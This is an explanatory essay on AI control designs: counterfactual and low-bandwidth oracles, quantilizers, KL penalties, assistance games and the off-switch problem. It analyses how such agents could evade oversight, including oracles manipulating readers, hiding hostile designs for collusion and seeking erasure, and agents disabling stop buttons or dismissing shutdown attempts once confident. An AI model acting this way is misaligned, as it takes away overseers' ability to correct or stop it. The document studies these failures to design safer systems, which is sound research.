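*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release the oracle, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. The paper's counterfactual oracle has no reason to give that answer, because it gets no reward for answers that people read.

Usually the oracle's episode ends with a reward of 0 as soon as it answers, and people see the answer only afterwards. Occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone, an event they call an erasure. An automatic program then waits for the true outcome and scores the answer. The reward is

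R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. A proper scoring rule gives the highest average score to an answer equal to the expected value of F. One example is −(F − o)², and adding a constant keeps it proper.

The oracle therefore does best by answering with E[F | E], the expected value of F when nobody reads the answer. Since nobody reads it in that case, the choice of answer can't change what happens. With an erasure rate of 1%, the laboratory agent's options look like this:

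| Answer | What happens if the staff read it | Average reward if every answer counts | Average reward if only unread answers count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | They use about 40 liters | 75 | **0.75** |
| 0 | They cancel their work and use none | **100** | −15.25 |
| 40, with a note persuading them to let the agent control the solvent | The agent makes sure they use exactly 40 | **100** | **0.75** |

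The note neither raises nor lowers the agent's reward, so the reward gives the agent no reason to leave it out. The laboratory should therefore accept only a number.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from forecasts that were erased before anyone read them, and its error on those fell to zero. Its published forecasts stayed wrong. If it forecast a profit of 6 for a company that would have earned 6, the company earned 7.8, whereas a published forecast of 10.5 would have been correct.

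### The price of an erasure

At a 1% erasure rate, only about one question in a hundred gives a training signal. If each scored answer reduces the agent's remaining error by 10%, cutting the error to a tenth of its original size takes 22 scored answers, or about 2,200 questions. At a 10% erasure rate, it would take about 220 questions, but the staff would lose one answer in ten.

Users of a counterfactual oracle can't safely recover a lost answer by asking again. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. Rubi and Johannes expect people to ask repeatedly anyway, perhaps in different words, and the oracle would then learn from outcomes that its other answers had influenced.

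The program also needs an outcome to score. An oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if people test the treatment after an erasure. *Contest*, the post announcing Armstrong's later competition for good questions, describes a way to choose among a million research projects. People commit to funding two random teams after an erasure and comparing them a year later, and they ask the oracle which team it expects to win most consistently. If only funded teams can supply a score, the program could score a particular recommendation about once in 50 million questions, or once in 500 if there were ten projects.

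According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best suggestions had the counterfactual oracle predict what people would have achieved by doing some difficult work themselves. One entry asked it to predict the best posts on a research forum over a coming period. People have to do the work only when the oracle's answer is erased, but if they could never achieve the result, there is no outcome to score the prediction against.

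### A short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle instead chooses from a list of answers that people have judged safe, such as yes and no. People read every answer, and the reward depends on what happens afterwards. If the question is which of five stocks will do best, the oracle might get a reward of 1 for naming the best performer, 0.75 for the second best and 0 for the worst.

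The list limits what the oracle can write, but an answer can still come true because people read it. If the laboratory asks which supplier will serve it best and gives the named supplier most of its orders, that supplier may do best because of those orders. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions where naming an answer doesn't change which answer is right. For questions with no obvious outcome, such as which research project to fund, they suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a project chosen at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice did.

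An answer chosen from a list of 32 carries 5 bits of information. If two oracles each supply half of a 10-bit answer, together they can choose among 1,024 combinations, some of which may be dangerous even though each half is safe. This is a risk unless people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

### An incentive to be erased

A counterfactual oracle gains nothing by influencing its readers, but it may gain by making its forecasts less likely to be read. Under the laboratory's scoring rule, a forecast of 40 receives an average reward of 75 if it is unread and 0 if it is read, so raising the erasure rate from 1% to 2% would double the agent's expected reward.

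Without the added 100, the rule would be −(F − o)² and the incentive would reverse. An unread forecast would be worth −25 on average, so the agent would prefer that people always read its answers. It would be indifferent only if the honest answer earned 0 on average, which here requires adding 25. The right constant differs from question to question, and estimating it raises the same difficulty as estimating the compensation for a stop button. It is safer to choose which answers go unread by a random draw that the agent can neither predict nor affect.

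An oracle might also find a way to corrupt the program that scores it. Turner raised this objection in the comments on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, since a physical system computes the score. A program that only compares two stored numbers gives the oracle few opportunities to do this. But an oracle that wants a small error could try to change the outcome it predicted, which the program can't prevent.

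### Several oracles at once

Hiding one oracle's answer achieves little if people read another's. Rubi and Johannes imagine two companies that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what prices would be if nobody read its own forecast, while still accounting for people reading the other's. As each adjusts to the other, both may arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast.

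The numbers from the company experiment show how this happens. Suppose two oracles, each with an erasure rate of 1%, forecast the profit of the company that would otherwise earn 6, and investors react to whichever forecast they can see. When one oracle's answer disappears, the other's is still public 99% of the time, so both settle on the forecast p for which

p = 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6p) + 0.01 × 6.

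The solution is about 10.4, close to the 10.5 that would come true without any erasures. Neither oracle intended to manipulate anyone.

Oracles could also cooperate deliberately. In *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, Armstrong conceded that this could defeat both of his designs. Two counterfactual oracles could each hide, in the least significant part of its answer, the design of a hostile AI that would give the other the maximum reward. Each oracle would benefit when people read the other's answer but not its own. This requires each oracle to reason that a similar oracle will probably make the same choice, and Armstrong didn't claim that oracles would automatically reason this way. A two-digit forecast is too short to contain such a design.

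A future hostile AI could use an oracle to influence the present. In one entry in Armstrong's contest, people promised that after an erasure they would wait a week and then write the most useful message they could to their past selves, which the oracle would predict. If a hostile AI took over during that week and wrote the message, the oracle would deliver it to people in the present. A chain of such questions could relay a message from much further in the future.

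One commenter proposed breaking the chain by not using oracles after an erasure for as long as the forecast covers, and buying "erasure insurance" against the loss. Another commenter's point suggests that separate developers could use the same random draw, so that all their answers disappear together. This would work only if every developer joined.

### An oracle that remembers

Both of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs treat each question as a separate episode, but a brain-like agent remembers earlier questions and learns how the staff respond to its answers. Suppose a forecast of 45 would lead the staff to adopt a schedule that makes their later use of solvent exactly predictable. Giving that forecast raises the agent's expected squared error by 25 in the 1% of cases that are scored, which lowers its expected reward on that question by 0.25. Its expected reward on every later question is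 then 0.25 higher. An agent that counts rewards from later questions therefore has a net gain from the second later question onward.

A short list of allowed answers also gives less protection if the oracle remembers earlier questions. One question a day with 32 possible answers adds up to 1,825 bits in a year, enough for about 228 characters of text. As with other myopic objectives, the programmers would have to limit both training and planning to one question at a time.

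The learned goal may be a bigger problem. In the scored cases, the agent earns reward when its forecast turns out right, so its value function may come to assign high value to the thought "my answers turn out right". The agent can't influence the outcome in those cases, so the reward doesn't distinguish this goal from predicting what would happen if nobody read the answer. But people will read 99 answers in 100, and a planner that wants its answers to turn out right will forecast 0. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises a similar concern about an AI that maximizes the long-term accuracy of its predictions, since it might do so by making the world more predictable.

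Training would eventually discourage this. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Paul Christiano recommends deciding which cases to score only after the system has answered, so that it can't behave differently when the score counts. Under that scheme, an agent that forecasts 0 scores −1,525 at the first erasure. But by then the staff will have read, on average, 99 such forecasts, which takes more than eight years at one question a month. The correction would come too late if one answer were enough to get the agent released.

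A brain-like agent also chooses what to think about, and its value function guides that choice. Before answering, it might look for forecasts that the staff would obey. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues more generally that an oracle interacting with a persistent world is an agent whose actions are text. Rubi and Johannes would prefer an oracle that doesn't know it can affect the world, but they note that it might infer that it can from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions". A brain-like agent, whose world model includes itself, would probably learn this quickly.

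The learned world model has the advantage of learning from everything the agent observes, including the months when staff read the forecast, so the few scored answers don't have to teach it how the laboratory works. It also allows Holtman's version of the oracle, in which erasures happen only in the agent's planning world and people receive every real answer. There is then no real erasure to cause or prevent.

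The drawback is that experience can't directly correct the model's prediction of a month with an unread forecast, because nobody ever observes one. Actually erasing a few forecasts would test that prediction, but then nobody could use them. The programmers would also have to find and cut the connection between the answer and its readers in a model whose variables have no labels. The planner would have to evaluate answers by the scoring rule instead of the learned goal.

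### Predictors with no stake in their answers

More recent work tries to avoid creating an agent. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor on a fixed dataset, as part of a design called Scientist AI. No training signal may depend on what happens when people use the predictor's answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on results, and developers also may not choose between versions by how accurate they are after release. The predictor keeps no memory between questions.

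The dataset separates facts from claims. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company's statement that its product is safe counts as evidence that the company made the statement, but does not settle whether the product is safe. Separate code, which people can inspect, does any planning and withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that the risk of harm is too high.

Bengio and colleagues proved that the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most

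C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the data equally well, before training favors any of them, and C limits the factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that both numbers are small because serious harm would need many coordinated errors and nothing in the training rewards such errors. They haven't measured either number. They also have no finished program for separating facts from claims, and the result doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse or the safety of agents built around the predictor.

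A brain-like agent violates most of these conditions. It learns by reinforcement, it remembers, and the consequences of its answers become its next training data. Its programmers could copy the world model and use the copy as a predictor, but the copy would have learned from situations the agent chose to enter.

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects to asking an oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer. People who read the answer know that this assumption is false, so the answer describes a different world from the one they are in. He accepts that answers influence people and wants to prevent the oracle from choosing among answers that would come true if given.

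In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. A forecast of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would come true if announced, so an oracle that picks one of them is also picking her chance of success. Heitzig's oracle instead uses a fixed rule to choose a range. If the oracle declines to answer, her chance is 0.4. Starting from there, repeated forecasts and people's reactions to them would lower it to 0.1. The rule therefore gives a range of 0.1 to 0.4, assuming that announcing a range never moves people further than announcing single numbers within it. A more even-handed rule includes every forecast that would come true, but the resulting range, 0.1 to 0.9, is too wide to be much use to her.

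The narrower range depends heavily on the estimate of what happens without an answer. If that estimate were 0.79, the range would be 0.1 to 0.79, but if it were 0.81, the range would be 0.81 to 0.9. An oracle with a preference about the startup could bring about the outcome it prefers by slightly changing this estimate. Heitzig's design addresses this by training the network that makes the estimates only for accuracy and using a separate program to compute the range. In a brain-like agent, the value function guides the thinking that produces the estimates, so moving the final calculation into a separate program would not be enough.

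## Quantilization with the agent's own model of human behavior

Heitzig's oracle computes its answer by a fixed rule, so the agent can't pick the answer it prefers. Quantilization similarly limits an agent's choice of actions. The agent ranks plans by expected reward, then draws one at random from the top fraction of what people would do. It therefore rarely chooses the extreme plans where an error in the reward does the most damage. Jessica Taylor introduced the idea in *Quantilizers* (2016), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit.

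### The definition and the bound

A quantilizer needs a number q between 0 and 1 and a base distribution, which gives the probability that a person would take each action. A q-quantilizer

1. ranks the actions by expected reward;
2. goes down the ranking until the actions it has passed make up a fraction q of the base distribution;
3. picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

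MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. The agent copies people when q is 1 and, as q approaches 0, picks the best action a person might conceivably take.

In the laboratory, the best tenth of what the staff do consists of the override (0.1%), the shortcut (4.9%) and enough of the standard plan to fill the remaining 5%. Dividing by 0.1 gives the agent's own probabilities: 1% for the override, 49% for the shortcut and 50% for the standard plan. Its average reward is

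0.5 × 10 + 0.49 × 14 + 0.01 × 20 = 12.06,

compared with about 10.2 for an agent that copies the staff.

The quantilizer is ten times as likely as the staff to choose the override, which is the largest increase possible at q = 0.1. Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it, and h(a) the harm it does, which is never negative.

- If a lies wholly within the top fraction, Q(a) = D(a)/q.
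- If a lies on the edge, only part of its base probability counts, so Q(a) is less than D(a)/q.
- If a lies below the edge, Q(a) = 0.

So Q(a) is at most D(a)/q for every action. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)·h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·h(a).

The agent's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what the staff's would be. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm consists of or includes it in the reward. Suppose the shortcut does 1 unit of harm, the override does 1,000, and the reward module measures neither.

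| q | Standard | Shortcut | Override | Expected reward | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the staff) | 95% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 10.21 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 12.06 | 10.49 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 14.60 | 100.9 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20 | 1,000 |

With these numbers, copying the staff is the best policy. Its reward minus its harm is 9.16, compared with 1.57 for the quantilizer at q = 0.1. If the override did only 20 units of harm, the quantilizer would do better, scoring 11.37 against 10.14 for copying. Quantilization is therefore better than copying when the hidden harms are moderate, or when people almost never cause the serious ones.

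*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains that no strategy offers a better guarantee than quantilizing if the reward may overrate plans by any amount but can't underrate them by more than a fixed amount. Under those conditions, a strategy that sometimes takes actions people never take has no guarantee. If instead the harm of each plan has a ceiling but the reward may underrate plans without limit, either copying people or maximizing the reward offers a better guarantee than quantilizing.

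Carey also trained agents on three games with flawed rewards, using between 380 and 3,835 recorded human games for each. For example, the reward for a hopping robot measured how far it leaned forward, and the agent that maximized this reward fell over. The maximizer exploited the flaw in all three games and did worse than the quantilizers. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also much better than plain imitation at hopping, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including video pinball, the only game where the theory gave a guarantee. The networks only approximated a quantilizer, since they learned to copy the best recorded games.

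MIRI also claims that quantilizers have an advantage over agents that settle for a good-enough result. Such an agent might build a maximizer, because maximizers reliably achieve good-enough results. A quantilizer would rarely build one if people rarely did. This would not help in a laboratory whose staff already hand work to AI. If they let an automated optimizer handle 5% of their orders, and those orders earned the most, a 0.1-quantilizer would use the optimizer for half of its orders.

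### Separate decisions and whole plans

The factor of 1/q applies to each draw, and the factors multiply. Suppose the override takes five steps, one on each of five days: borrow a key, switch off the log, send the night guard home, remove the stop button for cleaning and start the equipment. The staff take each step for innocent reasons on one day in ten, independently of the others, so the probability that they complete the sequence is 1 in 100,000. If each step has the highest expected reward on its day, an agent that quantilizes every day with q = 0.1 is certain to take all five. The agent is therefore 100,000 times as likely as the staff to complete the override, even though it stays within the bound each day.

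The agent could instead draw complete five-day plans from the staff's distribution and pick one from the best tenth. The bound then covers the whole sequence, which the agent chooses at most once in 10,000 times. Carey does the same for games, treating a policy for the entire game as a single action. *Explained Simply*, an online explanation of quantilizers, similarly warns about quantilizing each day of stock trading separately, since the days can be correlated.

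Longer plans also make the agent less useful. Suppose the staff handle 1,000 orders a year, independently of one another. Good and bad orders mostly balance out, so even the best tenth of years average only about 10.26 per order, against 10.21 for all years, and quantilizing over a whole year loses almost all of its gain. If the agent quantilizes each order separately, it keeps the gain, but its chance of locking out the stop button at least once in 100 orders is 63%, compared with 10% for the staff.

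For a brain-like agent, the end of a plan is as hard to define as the end of an episode. The agent also makes many small decisions about what to think about before it chooses a plan. Quantilizing each of these decisions would multiply the risk again, but quantilizing only the finished plan would leave the value function in control of the thinking.

### Where the base distribution comes from

A language model trained only on human text, before any reinforcement learning, already provides a base distribution. *Explained Simply* suggests drawing N answers from it and keeping the best. In the laboratory example, the best of ten plans would be the standard plan 60% of the time, the shortcut 39% and the override 1%. The same bound applies, since a plan can be chosen only if the model draws it, and the chance of drawing it at least once in N attempts is at most N times its base probability.

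Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, doubts that this achieves much. He argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful, and that it takes a lot of computation for the advantage it brings. With q = 0.001, the agent would have to generate and evaluate about a thousand plans for every one it carried out. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Quantilization* likewise describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

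A brain-like agent doesn't come with a sampler of human behavior. Its model of humans predicts people as an observer sees them, and predicting an action doesn't make the agent take it. The programmers would have to make the planner imagine a staff member at the controls, draw one of her likely actions, translate it into something the agent can do, predict the result, and repeat until the plan is complete. The value function would rank the finished plans, and ordinary code would make the random choice. Something close to this has worked with a learned world model. Carey reports that Mishra and colleagues independently developed quantilization as a planning method in 2017, ranking policies by how well the model predicted they would do.

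In a brain-like agent, the value function influences which ideas come up, so the imagined colleague may start to propose what the agent would like to do. If this makes the override ten times as common among the samples, quantilizing makes it ten times as common again, for a hundredfold increase in total. The programmers could turn off the value function's influence during sampling, but the agent might then predict people less well.

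The predictions could also be too accurate. If the agent knows its colleague well enough to be certain that she will follow the standard procedure, the base distribution contains only that plan, and the quantilizer can only copy it. The programmers could vary the imagined situation slightly, for example by listing the plans in a different order or making the room colder. People often fail to choose a plan because it didn't occur to them, not because they judged it bad, so these changes would bring more of their possible plans into the distribution.

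It is also unclear what a person would do in the agent's place. If the model imagines someone about to switch the colleague off permanently, it will probably predict that she resists, so the programmers would have to ask what she would do as the equipment's operator rather than as the equipment itself. Her actions can also have different effects when the agent carries them out. A person who copies a folder to a memory stick usually does no harm, but if the folder contains the agent's own program, the agent has made a second agent.

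Continual learning adds another danger if the human model learns from the laboratory's records without noting who handled each order. Suppose that after the agent has worked for a while with q = 0.1, the records show overrides in 1% of orders. Once the model has learned this rate, the agent chooses the override for 10% of orders, and after another round of learning, for every order. The base distribution should therefore include only actions that people chose themselves.

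### Can imitation keep up with a learner?

Suppose the agent works out a new chemical route that earns 40, and the staff would find it for one order in a million. With q = 0.1, the agent uses the route for one order in 100,000. To use it half the time, the agent needs q = 0.000002. But the highest-scoring two-millionths of the staff's behavior are split equally between the new route and the override, so the agent locks out the stop button the other half of the time.

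A better base distribution would show what the staff would do if they had learned what the agent has learned. Byrnes, in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), argues that imitation can't supply this in practice. He imagines a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, trained to imitate another program as that program learns the video game Breakout over a million steps. The transformer's builders then freeze its weights and let it predict one move after another. Byrnes doesn't expect it to keep improving for ten million more moves, as the original program would. An ideal predictor that considered every possible algorithm would find the program's learning algorithm and run it, but a transformer with fixed weights would have to reproduce millions of weight changes that build on one another, using only its temporary activity.

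Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. A language model can imitate a man named Joe as he is today, or after a month of studying category theory. Byrnes doesn't think it can imitate Joe's learning well enough to predict what Joe would do after spending years building a field that is missing from the training data.

One commenter replied that a model can write notes to itself and read them later. Byrnes answered with the example of a language model that has never seen any linear algebra but has a textbook on the subject in front of it. Each time the model produces a word, it has to make sense of the textbook from scratch, and its notes only add to the text it has to make sense of. The commenter thought that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations it could absorb quickly, but nobody has tested this.

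Another commenter attributed the limit to the transformer rather than to imitation. A transformer's depth determines how many learning steps it can carry out in one pass, while a network that keeps an internal state could go on learning. A reader built a small network of this kind that learned to imitate a standard algorithm for choosing among slot machines. It was trained on 50 steps and kept learning successfully up to step 100. Byrnes accepts that such a network could imitate a large learning algorithm in principle, but he doubts that anyone could train or run it at a useful scale. Other commenters pointed to methods that quickly turn new documents into weight changes. Byrnes replied that these don't count as real continual learning, which in his sense builds new ways of understanding the world and doesn't just add information.

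The programmers could keep updating a quantilizer's human model as the staff learn new things, but it would be harder to predict people who know what only the agent has discovered. Although a brain-like agent has a learning algorithm, it would have to simulate much of a year to predict how a colleague would act after spending that year studying its discoveries. Even if Byrnes's argument is right, a quantilized agent could still be useful, because people already know enough to do a great deal of valuable work. Byrnes thinks a model that has read billions of lines of code can do a programmer's eight-hour task without learning anything new. Quantilization limits the agent most when its main advantage is what it has learned for itself.

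### Penalties for diverging from a base policy

Developers of language models commonly use a relative of quantilization. During reinforcement learning, they subtract a penalty from the reward for diverging from a base policy, usually the model as it was before this training. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ π(a)·ln(π(a)/D(a)),

where π(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a and D(a) is its probability under the base policy. The unit is the nat. A derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that the best policy under this penalty is proportional to

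D(a)·exp(R(a)/β),

where R(a) is the reward. With β = 2, the laboratory agent would earn about as much as the quantilizer, but it would choose the override ten times as often.

| Method | Standard | Shortcut | Override | Expected reward | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 12.06 | 0.83 nats |
| KL penalty, β = 2 | 65% | 25% | 10% | 12.01 | 0.63 nats |

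The quantilizer diverges more overall, but it limits how much the probability of each action can increase. The KL penalty allows a large increase for any one action if the reward is high enough. If the agent found a version of the override that earned 60 instead of 20, the quantilizer would still choose it for 1% of orders, while the agent with the KL penalty would choose it almost every time.

This difference matters most when the reward's errors have heavy tails, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. If one plan in a million looks 1,000 points better than it is, an agent that picks it 1% of the time and otherwise copies the staff raises its expected reward by 10 and diverges by only about 0.08 nats. If one plan in a trillion looks a million points better than it is, picking it once in 100,000 times gains the same 10 points with a divergence of about 0.00015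 nats. If this pattern continues, with rarer plans having ever larger errors, no value of β removes the incentive to exploit them. With normally distributed errors, even a one-in-a-trillion plan would look only about seven standard deviations better than it is, and a strong enough penalty would outweigh the gain. The 0.1-quantilizer picks a one-in-a-million plan at most once in 100,000 times, however large the error.

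Both methods depend on the accuracy of the base distribution. If the staff would never take an action but the human model gives it a probability of 0.1%, a 0.1-quantilizer may take it 1% of the time, which is more than any multiple of the staff's rate of zero. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a careful predictor will make many such errors in unfamiliar situations, because it can't rule out what it has never had a chance to observe. An agent that copies the predictor exactly then has zero divergence from the predictor but infinite divergence from the staff.

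They proved a stronger result for an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about people and gives shorter ones more weight. For any hypothesis about the staff, there is another that agrees with it until some unprecedented event, such as the first fire in the laboratory, and then predicts that they will do whatever earns the most reward. Both fit the records so far equally well. If the altered hypothesis takes 20 more bits to write down, it has at least about a millionth of the original's weight. A reward-seeking agent can wait for the event and then do what the altered hypothesis predicts. Its divergence from the imitator is then about 14 nats, however long it continues afterwards. More data about people hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before remain possible.

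A quantilizer that picks a single plan for its whole working life can diverge by at most ln(1/q), or 2.3 nats at q = 0.1, well below the 14-nat figure. If it quantilized once a day, it could reach 14 nats in about a week.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model. One copy played a student, and an agent based on the same model played a teacher. The agent earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. Over a whole conversation, it could diverge from the base model by at most 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing, and an empty reply counted as neutral. Most of the divergence came at the start, since after a few silent turns the base model was also likely to stay silent. With 10 nats, the teacher moved in the same direction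 with less success. GPT-3.5 rated the base model's teaching better in about 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 89% with the 20-nat agents.

A divergence of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behavior that the base model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues thought it implausible that real teachers repeatedly responded to a student with silence even that often, so the agent had probably exploited an error in the model of people. Silence happened to be simple, but the experiment doesn't confirm the theory's broader claim that strategies with nearly the highest possible reward are simple in general.

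Their remedy is an imitator that considers every still-plausible hypothesis and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one hypothesis predicts that, in a new situation, the staff will follow the standard plan 90% of the time and take the shortcut 10%, while another predicts the standard plan 60% of the time and a call to the supervisor 40%. The agent then follows the standard plan with probability 0.6 and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.4. If the true hypothesis is among those it considers, the agent never overestimates the probability of an action. A quantilizer that used this distribution, and counted asking for help as harmless, would again have a bound relative to the real staff's behavior.

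In the theory, the imitator asks for help less often as it learns, but nobody has a practical way to compute the imitator. Cohen and colleagues say that using several models in place of all the plausible hypotheses may be a step in the right direction, though they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible. They also accept that ruling out radically inhuman behavior could limit what a superhuman system achieves. This limit would constrain a brain-like agent more as it learned, because each new skill would take it into situations where its hypotheses about the staff disagree, and it would have to stop and ask.

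## Assistance games with a learned human model

An agent in an assistance game uses its model of people to work out what they want and help them get it, whereas a quantilizer uses its model to predict what they would do. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) made assistance games prominent in AI safety. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped develop the idea, has since argued that such games could be the core of a way to control superintelligent AI.

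In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same world and share one reward function,

R(s, h, m; θ).

Here s is the state, h is the person's action, m is the machine's action and θ is what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The machine starts with a prior probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act. Solving the game means finding the pair of policies with the highest expected return.

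The machine gains nothing by fooling the person. If the laboratory agent tells its overseer that her faulty purification procedure is excellent, she may give the agent a high rating, but its reward depends on the purity she wants, and her batches will still be impure.

The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) summarizes two results from the original paper. Finding the best pair of policies reduces to a planning problem for a single agent that is uncertain about its world. The person can also do better by choosing actions that teach the machine what she wants than by acting as if she were alone. The planning problem was far too large for practical use. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cut its size by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the person is perfectly rational.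 In the larger games they could then solve, the person taught and the machine interpreted her actions as teaching.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether a machine that is uncertain about θ would let people switch it off. Suppose the laboratory agent is considering a cheaper reagent. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the change is worth 10 to the staff and a 40% chance that it is worth −20, because it would ruin their measurements. The agent has three options:

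- make the change without giving anyone a chance to stop it, which is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- announce the change and wait, so that a staff member can allow it or press the stop button.

If the staff member knows whether the change is good and decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. In general, the advantage of waiting is

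Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0),

where U is the value of the action to the person and π(U) is the probability that she allows it. Here Δ is 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is never negative if the person decides rationally, and that it is positive whenever the machine thinks the action might be good and might be bad.

This gives the agent a reason to keep the button working, for instance by changing its battery, which utility indifference does not.

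The result holds only if the button press gives the agent information about what the person wants. If the button went off at random half the time, waiting would be worth 0.5 × (−2) = −1, and the agent would prefer to switch itself off. If the staff member decides wrongly 10% of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6, so the agent still asks. But if, after months of watching the staff, the agent is 95% sure that the change is good, making it without asking is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. With the same error rate, waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 20 = 8.45, so the agent stops asking.

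| How often the staff decide wrongly | Confidence above which the agent stops asking |
|---|---|
| Never | None |
| 1% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 94.7% |
| 30% | 82.4% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula for a machine whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·P(correction).

Here π′(U) measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises, and a correction means that she overrules the machine's best guess. As the machine learns, σ² shrinks, and so does the term that favors waiting. *The Off-Switch Game* does not recommend that a machine always wait. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly found that, under several models of imperfect human judgment, a machine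 will disable the switch unless it is uncertain.

Programmers could make the agent more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but that would make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from added uncertainty grew with the number of actions available to the agent.

### Fully updated deference

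MIRI calls the main objection the problem of fully updated deference. The programmers hope that the AI will let people shut it down because people know something about its goal that it doesn't. But as the LessWrong article *updated deference* explains, the AI can usually do better by observing people to learn its goal. Once it has learned everything it can from them, it has no further reason to defer.

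Suppose the laboratory agent could find out whether the cheaper reagent is acceptable by reading the staff's notes, and would be wrong 5% of the time. Deciding from the notes is worth 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 20 = 5.3, compared with 4.6 for asking a person who errs 10% of the time. The agent therefore does best by disabling the button, reading the notes and then deciding. The model used by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumes that the person's decision is the only source of information about what she wants, and they acknowledge in their conclusion that a machine with other sources might disable its switch, learn from them and then decide.

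If the agent is right about what the staff want, they benefit from this. But an agent that is confident and wrong is dangerous, because it will also explain away their attempts to stop it. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that the staff want a plan that is in fact harmful. It believes that they press the button by mistake 10% of the time and fail to press it when they should 10% of the time. After one press it is still 99.1% sure, and after two it is 92.5% sure. Only a third press would make it abandon the plan, and only if it thinks the staff's mistakes are independent. If it thinks that one misunderstanding explains all three presses, it will carry on.

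Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute between MIRI and Russell's group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, with an AI that is supposed to optimize human preferences. The AI says it will cover the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color. It isn't sure what that color is and can learn it from people, but nothing they teach it about colors would make it give up paperclips. The AI's uncertainty helps only if it covers what the programmers got wrong.

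Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give another reason to keep an off switch. Even a machine that knew exactly what a person wanted might lack some fact that she has, and so choose an action she knows would be disastrous. The machine therefore has a reason to defer to her even after it has learned her preferences, but that reason weakens as it comes to know more than she does.

### Errors in the model of what people want

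Carey shows how a programming mistake removes the incentive to obey. In his example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, and θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the action either gains 2 or loses 50. A safe action is worth 1. In one case in ten, the programmers have made a sign error, and the AI's formula is 2 + 52θ. The faulty AI then values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever it learns about θ and whatever the person orders. Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, because the AI sees no benefit in using it. If the programmers instead hard-code the AI to obey shutdown orders, the person can order the safe action and then a shutdown, and her expected gain is 0.9. The hard-coding fails once the AI finds a way to avoid the state in which she can give the order.

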